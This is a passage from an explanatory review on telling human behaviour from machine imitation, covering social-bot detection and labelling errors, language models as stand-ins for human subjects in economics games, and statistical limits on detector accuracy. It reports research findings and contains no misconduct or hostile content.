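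Student teams built bots to win over simulated citizens on a social network in Capture the Narrative, a 2025 competition described in UNSW's *Inside the cyber competition that trains students to detect* (2025). Getting a post to trend quickly mattered more than writing it well. Teams gained influence by posting when rivals were offline, having their bots like and repost each other's content, and attacking candidates instead of praising them.

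That contest measured influence, not how well bots passed as human. Its simulated citizens were programs, so the results may not apply to people. Still, a bot maker may care about seeming human only enough to keep the accounts from being removed. Even easily recognised bots can achieve their purpose if nobody removes them in time, which is why DARPA rewarded speed.

### When hidden bots count as people

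All these measurements depend on knowing which accounts are bots, and on a real platform almost nobody knows. Researchers usually rely on human labellers, lists of accounts that a platform has removed, or bots that reveal themselves. Each of these sources misses the bots that are best at passing as human, so the data counts them as people.

Labelling errors can greatly affect a detector's measured accuracy. Suppose that 1,500 of 10,000 accounts are bots, and that labellers recognise 24% of them, the rate in the experiment with newer bots. The data then label 360 accounts as bots and the other 1,140 bots as human. Detector A flags only the 360 bots that labellers recognised. Detector B flags those and 840 of the bots they missed. Neither detector flags any real people.

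| Detector | Measured precision | True precision | Measured recall | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 24% |
| B | 30% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Detector A looks perfect although it misses three-quarters of the bots. Detector B is far better, but the 840 additional bots it finds all count as false positives. A research team choosing between them on these data would pick A, and A would also win a contest scored on them. AUC has the same problem. If the hidden bots have the same distribution of scores as the known ones, even a detector that separates bots from people perfectly would have a measured AUC of only 0.94, because 12% of the accounts labeled as people are bots.

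Training a detector on these labels makes the problem worse because it learns to classify the hidden bots' behaviour as human. Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge that their Telegram messages, downloaded in April 2025, may include some from automated accounts. Their Reddit messages date from 2018 or earlier, so they cannot come from recent language models. But people's writing changes, so these older messages become less representative of current human writing every year.

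There is also no agreed definition of a bot. Yang and colleagues point to the many accounts that even experienced researchers cannot easily classify. An account whose owner schedules posts in advance or lets a program answer some messages is neither fully human nor fully automated, so two careful labellers may disagree about it without either making a mistake.

Planting bots, as DARPA did, guarantees that those accounts are labeled correctly, but some of the other accounts may also be bots. The teams in 2015 had to find one particular set of bots. Twitter estimated that about 8.5% of its users were bots, so if the accounts in the challenge were typical, around 600 of them were bots of some other kind. A team that correctly identified one of these would have lost a quarter of a point. Planting campaigns on Telegram has the same limitation, because a "false positive" there might be a real campaign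 that nobody has exposed.

A closed platform such as DartPost removes this doubt, since the researchers know who or what controls every account, but it has few users and they are paid to be there. Simulating the users costs less. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a copy of their Telegram network in which a language model wrote every channel's posts. The copy followed the daily ups and downs of the real network fairly well, but every detector failed when they planted the same kinds of campaign in it. The simulated channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, so a group of accounts repeating one message no longer stood out.

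## Language models as players in economics experiments

Most subjects in laboratory games are students, whom researchers must recruit, schedule and pay. A language model can play the same game thousands of times at little cost, so researchers have begun to ask whether models could replace some of these subjects. Models could also help plan an experiment, or take part in one that would be unethical with people. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) mentions a simulation of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which subjects believed they were giving another person electric shocks.

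A model used like this is in effect an imitator, and it needs to match more than people's average choice. If half the people in a sharing game give away nothing and the other half give $50, a model that always gives $25 has the right average but behaves like none of them. So the spread of choices across runs of the model should match the spread across people. The model's choices should also change as people's do when the payoffs or the other players' behavior changes, because experimenters usually want to measure such changes.

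### A test of typical choices

*A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of chatbots with a very large human sample. Two versions of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, played six games, 30 times in each role. The human choices came from 88,595 people, mostly students, who had played the games on MobLab, a platform for classroom experiments.

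The games included the Ultimatum game and a five-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Dictator game, a player divides money with someone who has no say. In the Trust game, an investor passes money to a banker, the amount triples, and the banker decides how much to return. In the Public Goods game, four players choose how much to put into a shared pot. In the Bomb Risk game, a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open and earns money for each, but loses everything if one of them contains the bomb.

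The behavioural Turing test draws one of the chatbot's choices and one person's choice at random, and checks how common each is among people. The chatbot wins if its choice is more common, and ties if the two are equally common. In the first round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, 45.12% of people cooperated, so defecting was more common. GPT-4 cooperated in 91.67% of its sessions. It won only when it defected and the person cooperated, which happens 3.8% of the time (0.0833 × 0.4512). It lost when it cooperated and the person defected, which happens 50.3% of the time (0.9167 × 0.5488). The remaining 45.9% of comparisons were ties.

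Across all the games, GPT-4 won 45.2% of the draws and lost 31.3%, while GPT-3.5 won 30.0% and lost 45.3%. When Mei and colleagues compared people with other people, each side won about 39.5%. They concluded that GPT-4 passed and GPT-3.5 failed.

The test works like a detector that treats rare choices as a sign of a machine. Its AUC is the share of losses plus half the share of ties, which gives these results for GPT-4:

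| Role | Wins | Ties | Losses | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum, proposer | 66.1% | 33.9% | 0% | 0.17 |
| Bomb Risk | 66.0% | 18.5% | 15.5% | 0.25 |
| Public Goods | 63.4% | 20.6% | 15.9% | 0.26 |
| Trust, banker | 53.0% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 0.38 |
| Dictator | 45.6% | 20.6% | 33.9% | 0.44 |
| Ultimatum, responder | 38.8% | 18.6% | 42.6% | 0.52 |
| Trust, investor | 24.8% | 10.0% | 65.2% | 0.70 |
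| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3.8% | 45.9% | 50.3% | 0.73 |

The average AUC of 0.43 is fairly close to the 0.5 of a perfect imitation only because large deviations in opposite directions cancel out. NIST's plan to average AUCs across prompts has the same problem.

The best result in the table shows what is wrong with the rule. As the proposer in the Ultimatum game, GPT-4 always offered half. That was also the most common human offer, made by 33.9% of people, so GPT-4 could not lose. But a detector that knew GPT-4's habits would treat an offer of half as evidence of GPT-4 and any other offer as proof of a person, and its AUC would be 0.83. If it saw five offers from one source, all of them half, it could be almost certain that the source was GPT-4, because five randomly chosen people would all offer half only about once in 220 times. Mei and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but consider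 giving the judge knowledge of the machine's behaviour less in the spirit of Turing's game.

They also point out that they compared repeated answers from one chatbot with single answers from many people, and that one person asked 30 times might be just as consistent. This is a fair defence if the model represents one person, but it does not help a researcher who wants to replace 100 subjects with 100 runs of the model.

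### Generosity and spread

Where the chatbots differed from people, they were usually more generous. Many people kept all the money in the Dictator game, for example, but neither chatbot ever did. Mei and colleagues estimated how much weight each player put on its own payoff compared with the other player's. The best fit was 0.6 for people and 0.5 for both chatbots, which acted as if they were maximising the players' combined payoff.

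*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* also notes that the distribution of human choices tends to have several distinct peaks, which suggests several types of people, while the distribution of a model's choices usually has one. Greater capability may widen this difference. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes one group of studies in which models look human in aggregate and another in which they become more deterministic as they become more capable.

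Prompting can widen the spread of a model's choices. In the slides *AI Behavioral Science*, Mei and colleagues describe giving the model different characters, such as a naturally generous person who gives away 70% or an assertive one who gives 30%. A suitable mixture of characters can reproduce the human distribution, but choosing that mixture requires knowing the distribution first. The prompts that matched human behavior in different games also mostly fell into separate clusters, so a mixture that works in one game may fail in another.

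Fine-tuning a model on human answers also helps. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) cites work by Kolluri and colleagues in which training on past social-science experiments brought a model's answers 36% closer to the human distributions than the base model's. The remaining gap could still be easy for a detector to find. The paper also argues that the differences between people and models in standard games have persisted across new generations of models and new ways of prompting.

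### Playing with a partner

Repeated games can show how a player reacts to others, which a single choice cannot. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four other models play ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. GPT-4 also played against people.

In Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 had the same weakness as the old learning models in the Caltech trial. When its partner alternated between the two options, it kept choosing its own favourite and so matched the partner only half the time. When the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move, it was right from the fifth round on, but it didn't act on those predictions. Prompting it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own made it coordinate better with people, who also believed more often that they were playing with a human. The prompt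 therefore reduced a difference that a detector could have spotted easily.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that had defected once, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. It became more forgiving when told that other players sometimes make mistakes. But in Mei and colleagues' experiments, the chatbots often returned to cooperation while the other player was still defecting. The two studies used different payoffs, instructions and numbers of rounds, so a detector designed around GPT-4's play in one study could easily misjudge its play in the other.

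In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) tested whether models treat a lasting partner differently from a series of strangers. In their human data, people cooperated 56.1% of the time over 100 rounds with the same partner, but 28.5% when partners kept changing. Five small open models reacted much less than people did, or in the opposite direction. Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions, while Gemma's cooperation fell from 93% with the same partner to 88% with changing partners, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. The prompt called the options "blue" and "yellow" and described the model as a human with limited ability to calculate, but the models still did not behave like people. The evidence is weak because the models were small and Gao and Raffo seem to have run each version only once per model.

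More capable models can have the opposite problem. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used records of 411 people who each played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of 15 programs. Each program had a pattern that an attentive opponent could exploit. The researchers had four language models play 20 games against each program under similar conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. People did little better than chance against the three most complex non-adaptive programs, while these three models beat two of them. The fourth model, GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the games went on.

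To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short programs to make them predict the data better. The simplest program that predicted people well counted how often the opponent had played each move. The program for Gemini also took account of the opponent's previous move, and the one for GPT-5.1 used an even larger table. Suppose an opponent always follows paper with rock, rock with scissors and scissors with paper. A table of which move follows which would predict every move, while a simple count would be no help because the opponent plays each move a third of the time. People can still learn to beat this opponent by remembering which replies won, though presumably more slowly.

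These programs could serve as detectors. The human program predicted the models' moves less well than the models' own programs did, and the reverse was also true. Small differences add up over a long game. If one program gives a player's actual moves a probability of 0.45 on average (geometric mean) and another gives them 0.44, a single round is almost no evidence, but over 300 rounds the first program gives the full sequence of moves about 850 times the probability that the second does. In practice the evidence would be weaker, because the human program describes an average person and individuals differ.

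Wang and colleagues did not try to make the models play more like people. They contrast their results with a 2024 study of a ten-round version of the game, in which GPT-3.5 did no better than random play and GPT-4 did worse than people. A weak reaction to the opponent would have been a good sign of a machine then, but by early 2026 a detector for the best models would have had to look for reactions better than a person's.

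### Guessing what others will guess

In the number-guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. If people chose at random, the average would be about 50 and the best guess about 33. If everyone works that out and guesses 33, the best guess becomes 22, and so on down to 0. A player's guess is therefore a rough sign of how many steps of reasoning they took, or expected others to take.

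Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, gave five models 16 versions of this game from earlier human experiments and collected 50 answers per model for each version. In the prompt, they described the opponents and told the model that it belonged to the same group. The table gives average guesses in four versions. The first two have about 18 student players and a target of half or two-thirds of the average. The other two have two players and a target of two-thirds of the average.

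| Player | Half | Two-thirds | Two players, students | Two players, conference audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.1 | 36.7 | 35.6 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 | 22.2 | 23.6 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 16.2 | 21.7 | 13.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2 | 14.9 | 22.6 | 5.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 2.8 | 18.7 | 0.9 |

Every model's guesses shifted in the expected direction in all six comparisons that Alekseenko and colleagues checked, including those with angry opponents and with more reflective ones. But when the target rose from half to two-thirds of the average, people's guesses rose by 9.7, Gemini's by 5.7, and the other models' by 3.5 or less. A researcher using these models to predict the effect of that change would have got the direction right but badly underestimated the size.

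With only two players, the average lies midway between their numbers, so two-thirds of it is always closer to the lower one. The lower number therefore wins, and a player who picks 0 can't lose, whatever the opponent does. This makes 0 a weakly dominant strategy. Alekseenko and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the models' explanations, and it found this argument in none of them. Llama chose 0 nearly every time against the conference audience but averaged 18.7 against students. A player who understood that the opponent doesn't matter would have chosen 0 against both.

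This failure doesn't help a detector much because most people fail in the same way. In the original experiment, only 10% of students and 37% of the conference audience chose 0. The low guesses in the larger games are a better clue. In the first experiments of this kind, only 6% of people picked a number below 10. Llama's guesses averaged 2.0, so at least 80% of them must have been below 10. A detector that flagged every guess below 10 could therefore catch most of Llama's guesses while wrongly flagging about 6% of people. A single guess from GPT-4o mini is much harder to judge, but its guesses had a standard deviation of only about 5, so a set of them would probably look too similar to have come from different people.

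Changing the prompt moved the averages unpredictably. After a simple rewording, GPT-4o mini's average in the two-thirds game rose to 33.5, close to the human average of 36.7. When the researchers presented the game as a television show, Llama's average fell to exactly 0 in ten of the 16 versions. Telling the model it was angry, sad or unreflective had little effect overall. The researchers did not try fine-tuning.

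A different model could have matched the students better. Alekseenko and colleagues also tested Llama models of different sizes, and the one with 70 billion parameters came close to the students' averages in the first two versions (28.1 and 34.1, compared with 27.1 and 36.7). But it hardly reacted to a change of group in the two-player game, where it averaged 40.2 against students and 39.1 against the conference audience, while the human average fell by 14 between the two groups. The model with 405 billion parameters did react, but its averages in the first two versions were further from the students'.

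*Strategizing with AI* notes that models have been less sophisticated than people, rather than more, in the 11–20 money request game, which also tests how many steps ahead players think. The finding comes from *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024), which tested many conditions and found that most models failed to reproduce the human distribution.

### Favourite numbers in Colonel Blotto

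Some of the same researchers organised a tournament in which people and models competed directly (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026, *Not Yet*). They played a version of Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing limited resources. Each player distributes 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. No plan is best, because every plan loses to some other.

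Every plan played every other plan once. About 205 people entered each of three tournaments. The first had no models, the second included 23 models' plans, and the third included 207 plans from 26 models. People took all of the top ten places each time. In the third tournament, people won an average of 4.63 states per match, compared with 4.37 for the models.

The title's conclusion that humans outperform models does not hold for the best models. Each match was worth one point, so the 414 plans in the third tournament shared 85,491 points. The published results for the models add up to 36,316.5 points, an average of 175.4 per plan, which leaves an average of 237.6 for each human plan. But Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, Grok 4 291, GPT-5 277 and o3 268, all well above the human average, and Qwen3-Max was level with it.

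For a detector, the models' habits matter more than their scores. In the third tournament, 27.1% of the models' plans assigned more than 11 trips to exactly one state, compared with 6.8% of people's. This category includes the most obvious plan, which is to make 11 trips to eight states and 12 to the ninth. Nearly half the people concentrated on five states, but fewer than a fifth of the models did. In the models' plans, 42.9% of the numbers ended in 1, compared with 18.5% in people's. On average, about 3.5 of the nine numbers in a person's plan ended in a digit from 3 to 9, compared with 1.4 in a model's plan. A detector could use these clues even on a single plan, without watching anyone play.

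People's reactions to their opponents would not have helped, because they hardly changed their plans between tournaments, even when machines replaced half their opponents. They were also an unusual group, recruited through YouTube and the researchers' social networks, about 80% male and with a median age of 23. Dagaev and colleagues did not test whether prompting or fine-tuning would remove the models' habits, though they expect that other prompts could change the results. Telling a model to avoid round or repeated numbers might be enough to hide its habits with digits, but getting it to choose a humanlike mixture of plans would be harder.

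### Telling one player from another

Most of these studies compare groups, but a contest's detector must judge individual records. Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026), in *Just Be Human*, built a detector that does this for survey answers. They asked 914 people and 12 language models 11 questions from research on cognitive biases, such as whether to take a sure loss of $800 or an 85% chance of losing $1,000. They trained a standard classifier on the answers, leaving out one model each time and testing the classifier on that model.

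The average AUC was 0.993, and it remained 0.993 when the classifier used only the three most informative questions. Against a system that another researcher had designed to pass as a human survey respondent, it was 0.983. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT 6 Astra, so newer models were still distinguishable from people. Some questions have a correct answer, such as how many two-person committees a group of ten people can form (45). A model that always answers these correctly may stand out, just as Turing thought a machine might be identified by its accuracy at arithmetic.

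The imitator in this test was built to get through surveys in general and had not practised on these questions. An entrant who had seen them could collect human answers and copy their pattern. The questions also involve only one player, so they cannot test how a model responds to another player's moves.

### What a two-sided tournament would need

No two-sided tournament seems to have used language models as imitators in economic games. The studies above include many of the parts such a tournament would need, but their models were mostly playing the game, not trying to pass as human. In rock-paper-scissors, a model told to pass as a student should miss some of the patterns it would exploit if it were told to win.

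The games would have to be new, because models have been trained on text about the Prisoner's Dilemma, and renaming its options does little to disguise it. Keeping the Caltech rule of collecting human play only after entries close would also stop entrants from fitting a mixture of characters to known human results. Any fine-tuning would have to teach the model something about people that carries over to other games.

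Histories should be long, because ten rounds may not reveal differences in how players learn that would be obvious in 300. Detectors should judge both single players and sets of players from the same source.

Some imitators should play against people. *BehaviorBench* (2026) observes that most studies have models play other models, and few use even recorded human play. When a person plays a model, a detector would see both players' moves but judge one player at a time, since the person's moves may look odd only because the partner is a machine. Players should not know who their partner is. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found that people have these expectations of a model, which could change how they play.

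The human records should come from several populations, such as students, older workers and people in different countries, and each imitator should be told which one to copy. Detectors could train on some populations and be tested on others in the final, which would expose any that had only learned how students play. Entering a second group from each human population, labeled as an imitator, would also help. Detectors should do no better than chance at telling this group from the first. If they did better, they would be responding to something other than the difference between people and machines.

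## What a detector's score says about the gap between humans and machines

If the best detector in such a tournament were right 60% of the time, that figure would depend both on how much the imitations differed from human play and on how good the detector was. Statistical theory can partly separate the two, because it gives the highest score any detector could reach for a given difference.

### Total variation distance

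In a made-up example, people and a program each divide $100 with a stranger, and a record is a single gift.

| Gift | People | Program |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 30% |
| $25 | 10% | 30% |
| $50 | 40% | 40% |

The total variation distance (TV) between two sources is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of records. Here it is 0.2, because gifts of $25 make up 30% of the program's records and 10% of people's, and no other set of gifts gives a larger difference. It also equals half the sum of the differences in the rows, (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/2. TV is 0 when the two sources produce each record with the same probability, and 1 when no record could come from both.

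The best possible detector knows both columns and names the likelier source of each record. Let h and m be the probabilities that a person and the program produce a given record. If half the records are human, the detector's accuracy is half the sum, over all possible records, of the larger of h and m. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the difference between them. The averages add up to 1 and the half-differences add up to TV, so

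best accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

In the example, the best accuracy any detector can achieve from a single gift is 60%. It does this by answering "person" for $0 and "program" for $25, and guessing when the gift is $50. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) uses an equivalent result, Le Cam's lemma. Under this lemma, a detector's false positive rate and its rate of missed machine records always add up to at least 1 − TV.

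By the same formula, if a detector has accuracy a on equal numbers of human and machine records, TV is at least 2a − 1, apart from sampling error. Pagan and colleagues' detector was right about 75% of the time on the social media replies that were hardest to detect with a single attempt, so the TV for those replies is at least about 0.5.

### Limits on AUC and the log score

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derive a similar limit for AUC. As a detector lowers its threshold, it flags a growing share of both machine and human records. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the first share against the second. At any threshold, the first share can exceed the second by at most TV, and it can never exceed 1. This rules out a triangle in the top left corner of the plot with two sides of length 1 − TV, so

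AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Best accuracy | Upper limit on AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.595 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.680 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.995 |

Practical uses of detection require a large total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing. For example, catching 90% of machine-written essays while flagging only 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89.

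The best detector does not always reach the AUC limit. For the gifts, the limit is 0.68, but ranking them in the best order ($25, then $50, then $0) gives an AUC of only 0.64. This example contradicts Chakraborty and colleagues' claim that a detector which compares h and m reaches the limit for any two sources. Such a detector achieves the lowest possible total of the two error rates at its best threshold, but to reach the AUC limit it would need the same margin at nearly every threshold. Sadasivan and colleagues show only that, for any human source, there is a possible machine source for which a detector reaches the limit.

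For the log score, the best detector has to report its actual estimate. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) gives the formula: the probability that a record is human is h/(h + m). In the example this is 62.5% for $0, 25% for $25 and 50% for $50. Write a for the average of h and m, so that h + m = 2a. The logarithm of the probability given to the truth is then −ln 2 + ln(h/a) for a human record and −ln 2 + ln(m/a) for a machine one. Averaging over equal numbers of both gives

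best expected log score = −ln 2 + JSD

where JSD = ½ Σ h ln(h/a) + ½ Σ m ln(m/a)

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure of how far apart two sources are. It runs from 0 for identical sources to ln 2 for sources with no records in common, where the best detector would get a perfect score of 0. For the gifts it is 0.039, so even the best detector would score −0.654, only slightly better than the −0.693 it would get by always answering one half.

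These formulas assume equal numbers of human and machine records. At Caltech, where machine records far outnumbered human ones, the starting point was −0.42. The winning detector's overall score is therefore no evidence that the machines differed from people, though its scores in two of the games are.

### Success proves more than failure

Apart from sampling error, a detector's score on fresh records sets a minimum for the gap between the two sources, but never a maximum. So in NIST's pilot, one detector's success outweighed other detectors' failures on the same texts. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) makes the same point about training an imitator against an imperfect detector, which reduces only a lower bound on the divergence and guarantees nothing about its true size.

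A detector has to be tested on fresh records because it can score well on the records it was built from by memorising their accidental features. Even on fresh records, the difference it picks up may have nothing to do with behaviour, as with the time stamps on the Caltech files.

Some differences between human and machine text exist in theory, but no real detector can find them. Language models choose their words using pseudorandom numbers, which a computer calculates from a starting value called a seed. The same prompt and seed always give the same text, so a model can give at most one answer to a prompt for each seed. People could write vastly more texts than that. The true TV is therefore almost 1, and a detector with a list of every possible machine answer would almost never be wrong. But if the seeds are long enough, no computer could finish the list. Sadasivan and colleagues therefore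 define a second version of TV that counts only the differences a reasonably fast program can find. The score from a contest between real detectors can at best approach this second version.

Sadasivan and colleagues also argue that detection will get harder as models improve, because better models should have a smaller TV from human text. Nobody can measure this directly for long texts, since almost every text occurs only once. Instead, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups, replaced each word or part of a word with its group, and compared the resulting sequences. The estimated TV from human web text fell steadily from the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, to the largest. But merging words can only hide differences, so apart from sampling error these figures are also minimums, and their fall doesn't prove that the true TV fell.

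### Judging many records from one source

A small gap in single records can become obvious in a large set. Chakraborty and colleagues compare sets of n independent records from each source and show that the total variation distance (TV) between the sets approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, unless the two sources are identical. They give the example of a Twitter account, which may have hundreds of posts to judge.

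A detector might be right 55% of the time on both human and machine records. It judges each record separately, then goes with the majority of those judgments.

| Independent records | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 401 | 98% |

A simple majority vote works here only because the detector is equally accurate on human and machine records. A detector that flags 30% of machine records and 20% of human ones is also right 55% of the time, but a majority vote would nearly always call the source human. The cutoff for calling a source a machine would have to be about a quarter of its records flagged, rather than half.

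According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the number of texts a detector needs grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and machine text, so halving the TV quadruples the number needed. That many texts are enough, but some differences can be detected with far fewer. Suppose a program writes like a person nine times in ten and otherwise writes something no person would. The TV is 0.1, which gives a best accuracy of 55% on one text, but a set of 50 texts contains at least one giveaway 99.5% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵⁰).

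Sadasivan and colleagues object that a detector often can't get many independent records. A teacher can't ask a student for a hundred essays, the sentences of one essay are related to each other, and a person may write some of a bot's posts. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their own result to related records and confirmed that a detector then needs more of them. If the detector's successes on different records from the same source have a correlation of just 0.05, a majority vote over 401 records is right about 67% of the time, compared with 98% for independent records, and adding more records hardly helps.

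In one experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues gave a simple detector two texts from the same source instead of a single text, and its AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. This gain is suspiciously large, because adding the scores of two independent texts should raise an AUC of 0.73 to only about 0.81 if the scores follow a bell curve. They built the pairs from a fixed collection, so the same texts may have appeared in both the training and test pairs. The gain that Trokhymovych and colleagues found when they judged whole accounts is more convincing, because those accounts came from outside the training data.

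Calling an AI "indistinguishable" from humans means little without saying how many records the detector saw. With enough records, a detector could also tell Caltech students from Pasadena students. A very large test can therefore establish a difference too small to matter, so the minimum it gives for the total variation distance (TV) is more informative than the fact that a difference exists.

### Sixty-seven judges and 2,680 answers

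Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, pooled many people's answers. They collected about 150 exam and homework problems from advanced undergraduate game theory courses at five American universities, and had GPT-5 write more with two prompts. The short prompt asked for original exam questions. The other, 277 lines long, added detailed advice and warned the model that an expert would try to identify its problems as machine-made. Gemini 3.0 Pro then rewrote every problem in a uniform style and wrote all the solutions, so that judges would have to rely on content. The final set had 90 human problems and 90 from each prompt.

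The judges were 35 economics PhD students and 32 undergraduates who had taken game theory. Each judged 40 problems, about half of them human, and earned 50 cents per correct answer. One group saw short-prompt problems with solutions, another long-prompt problems with solutions, and a third long-prompt problems without them.

On average the judges were right 50.9% of the time. The worst scored 30% and the best 70%, about the range expected from 67 people guessing. Neither PhD students nor undergraduates did significantly better than chance, and judges who expected to do well did not do well either.

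Golub and colleagues then tested all 2,680 answers together. They kept the answers fixed and shuffled the labels "human" and "machine" among the problems 10,000 times, recalculating the accuracy each time. If the two kinds of problem do not differ, the true labels should fit the answers no better than shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles that fit at least as well as the true labels.

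| Answers | Number | Accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompt, with solutions | 1,000 | 51.9% | 0.105 |
| Short prompt, with solutions | 760 | 50.3% | 0.488 |
| Long prompt, without solutions | 920 | 50.3% | 0.404 |
| Both groups with solutions | 1,760 | 51.2% | 0.002 |
| All | 2,680 | 50.9% | 0.014 |
| With solutions, medium or high confidence | 920 | 53.4% | 0.0006 |

(The paper's conclusion gives 0.012 for the last row.) Golub and colleagues conclude that no single judge could tell the problems apart but the judges together could, and that the evidence is in the solutions.

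The pooled p-values are probably much too low. No group's result was significant on its own, and results this weak should not combine to give a p-value of 0.014. The shuffled accuracies also averaged 48.8%, but they should average 50% if half the shuffled labels are "human", because each answer then has an even chance of matching its label.

The likely cause is an imbalance in the combined set. Two groups shared the same 90 human problems but saw different machine ones. If the versions with and without solutions count separately, the set has 180 human problems and 270 machine ones, so only 40% of the shuffled labels are "human". The judges answered "human" 56% of the time. The expected accuracy is then 0.56 × 0.4 + 0.44 × 0.6 = 0.488, which is exactly the published average. But the judges saw the two kinds about equally often, so their accuracy should be compared with 50%. That comparison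 gives a p-value of about 0.17 for all the answers.

The confident answers provide stronger evidence. The judges were right on 53.4% of these 920 answers, which has a p-value of about 0.02 when compared with 50%. This is some evidence that the judges noticed a difference, though it comes from one of several subsets that Golub and colleagues examined. They argue that the pooled result isn't due only to having more answers, because it got stronger when they dropped the uncertain ones. The corrected figures still support this argument, but weakly.

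A simple program provides much better evidence than the judges that the human and GPT-5 problems differ. Golub and colleagues trained a classifier on nine features, such as the number of words, equations and sub-questions. On problems it had not seen, it was right 70.0% of the time for the long prompt and 66.7% for the short one. These scores imply total variation distances of at least roughly 0.4 and 0.33, so the judges scored near chance because of their own limits as detectors. Telling GPT-5 to evade detection did not help and may have made its problems slightly easier to identify.

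The most consistent clue was the length of the solution divided by the length of the problem, which averaged 2.27 for the professors' problems, 1.96 for those GPT-5 wrote from the short prompt and 1.66 for those it wrote from the long one. Golub and colleagues take this as a sign that the professors' problems demand more reasoning per word of set-up. But the solutions were about the same length (293, 312 and 299 words). The ratios differ mainly because GPT-5's problems were longer, at 165 and 188 words compared with the professors' 149, so the professors may just have been more concise.

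Pooling several judges' answers on each problem would not have helped much. Each problem had about six answers on average, and the share of correct answers varied between problems no more than it would if the judges were guessing. Voting also lowers accuracy when judges share a mistaken idea. In the three-party Turing test, judges comparing GPT-4.5 with a person were right 27% of the time. If 11 independent judgements each had that chance of being right, the majority would be right about 5% of the time.

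### Training an imitator against a detector

A contest can also run automatically, with each side learning from the other. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which one neural network produces imitations, such as pictures of faces, and another estimates the probability D that a picture is real. The value of the game is

average of ln D over real records + average of ln(1 − D) over imitations

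Training adjusts the detector to raise this value and the imitator to lower it. With equal numbers of real and imitated records, the value is twice the detector's log score, so GANs use essentially the Caltech scoring rule. Against a perfect detector, an imitator can lower the value only by reducing the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distributions of real and imitated records. The game ends when the two distributions are the same and the detector outputs one half for every record.

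Real training does not have to end there. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the proof assumes each side can freely change its response to every possible record. A neural network can change only its internal settings, each of which affects its responses to many records, so the proof does not apply.

The contest can fail by cycling endlessly. Suppose people choose heads and tails equally often, but the imitator can only learn to always choose the same one. When it settles on heads, the detector learns to flag heads. The imitator switches to tails, the detector learns to flag tails, and the imitator switches back. Each new imitator beats the latest detector without being any more humanlike than the first. Galat and Rizoiu's retrained text detector had a similar problem, since it caught the imitations but missed the model's unaltered texts.

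Another failure is narrow imitation. *Dual Discriminator Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) notes that GANs tend to produce samples with little diversity. Each sample may look convincing, as GPT-4's offer of half did in the Ultimatum game, but a set of them would not resemble a set of human records. A detector given several records at once can catch this, and some researchers have built such detectors into training.

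### Learning the rules of a robot swarm

*Turing learning* (Li, Gauci and Groß, 2016) used the same idea to work out the rules behind a behaviour. It cites a 2015 study in which people could tell real schools of fish from simulated ones, even though the simulation matched the real fish on the measurements the researchers had chosen. With a detector that learns what to look for, researchers don't have to choose measurements in advance.

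Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots whose rules they knew. Each robot could sense only whether another robot was directly in front of it. Four numbers between −1 and 1 set the speeds of its two wheels when it sensed a robot and when it didn't, and with the right numbers the robots gathered in a cluster. An imitator was a set of four numbers that controlled one robot placed among ten that followed the original rules. The detectors were small neural networks that received only how fast a robot moved and turned over ten seconds, not what it sensed.

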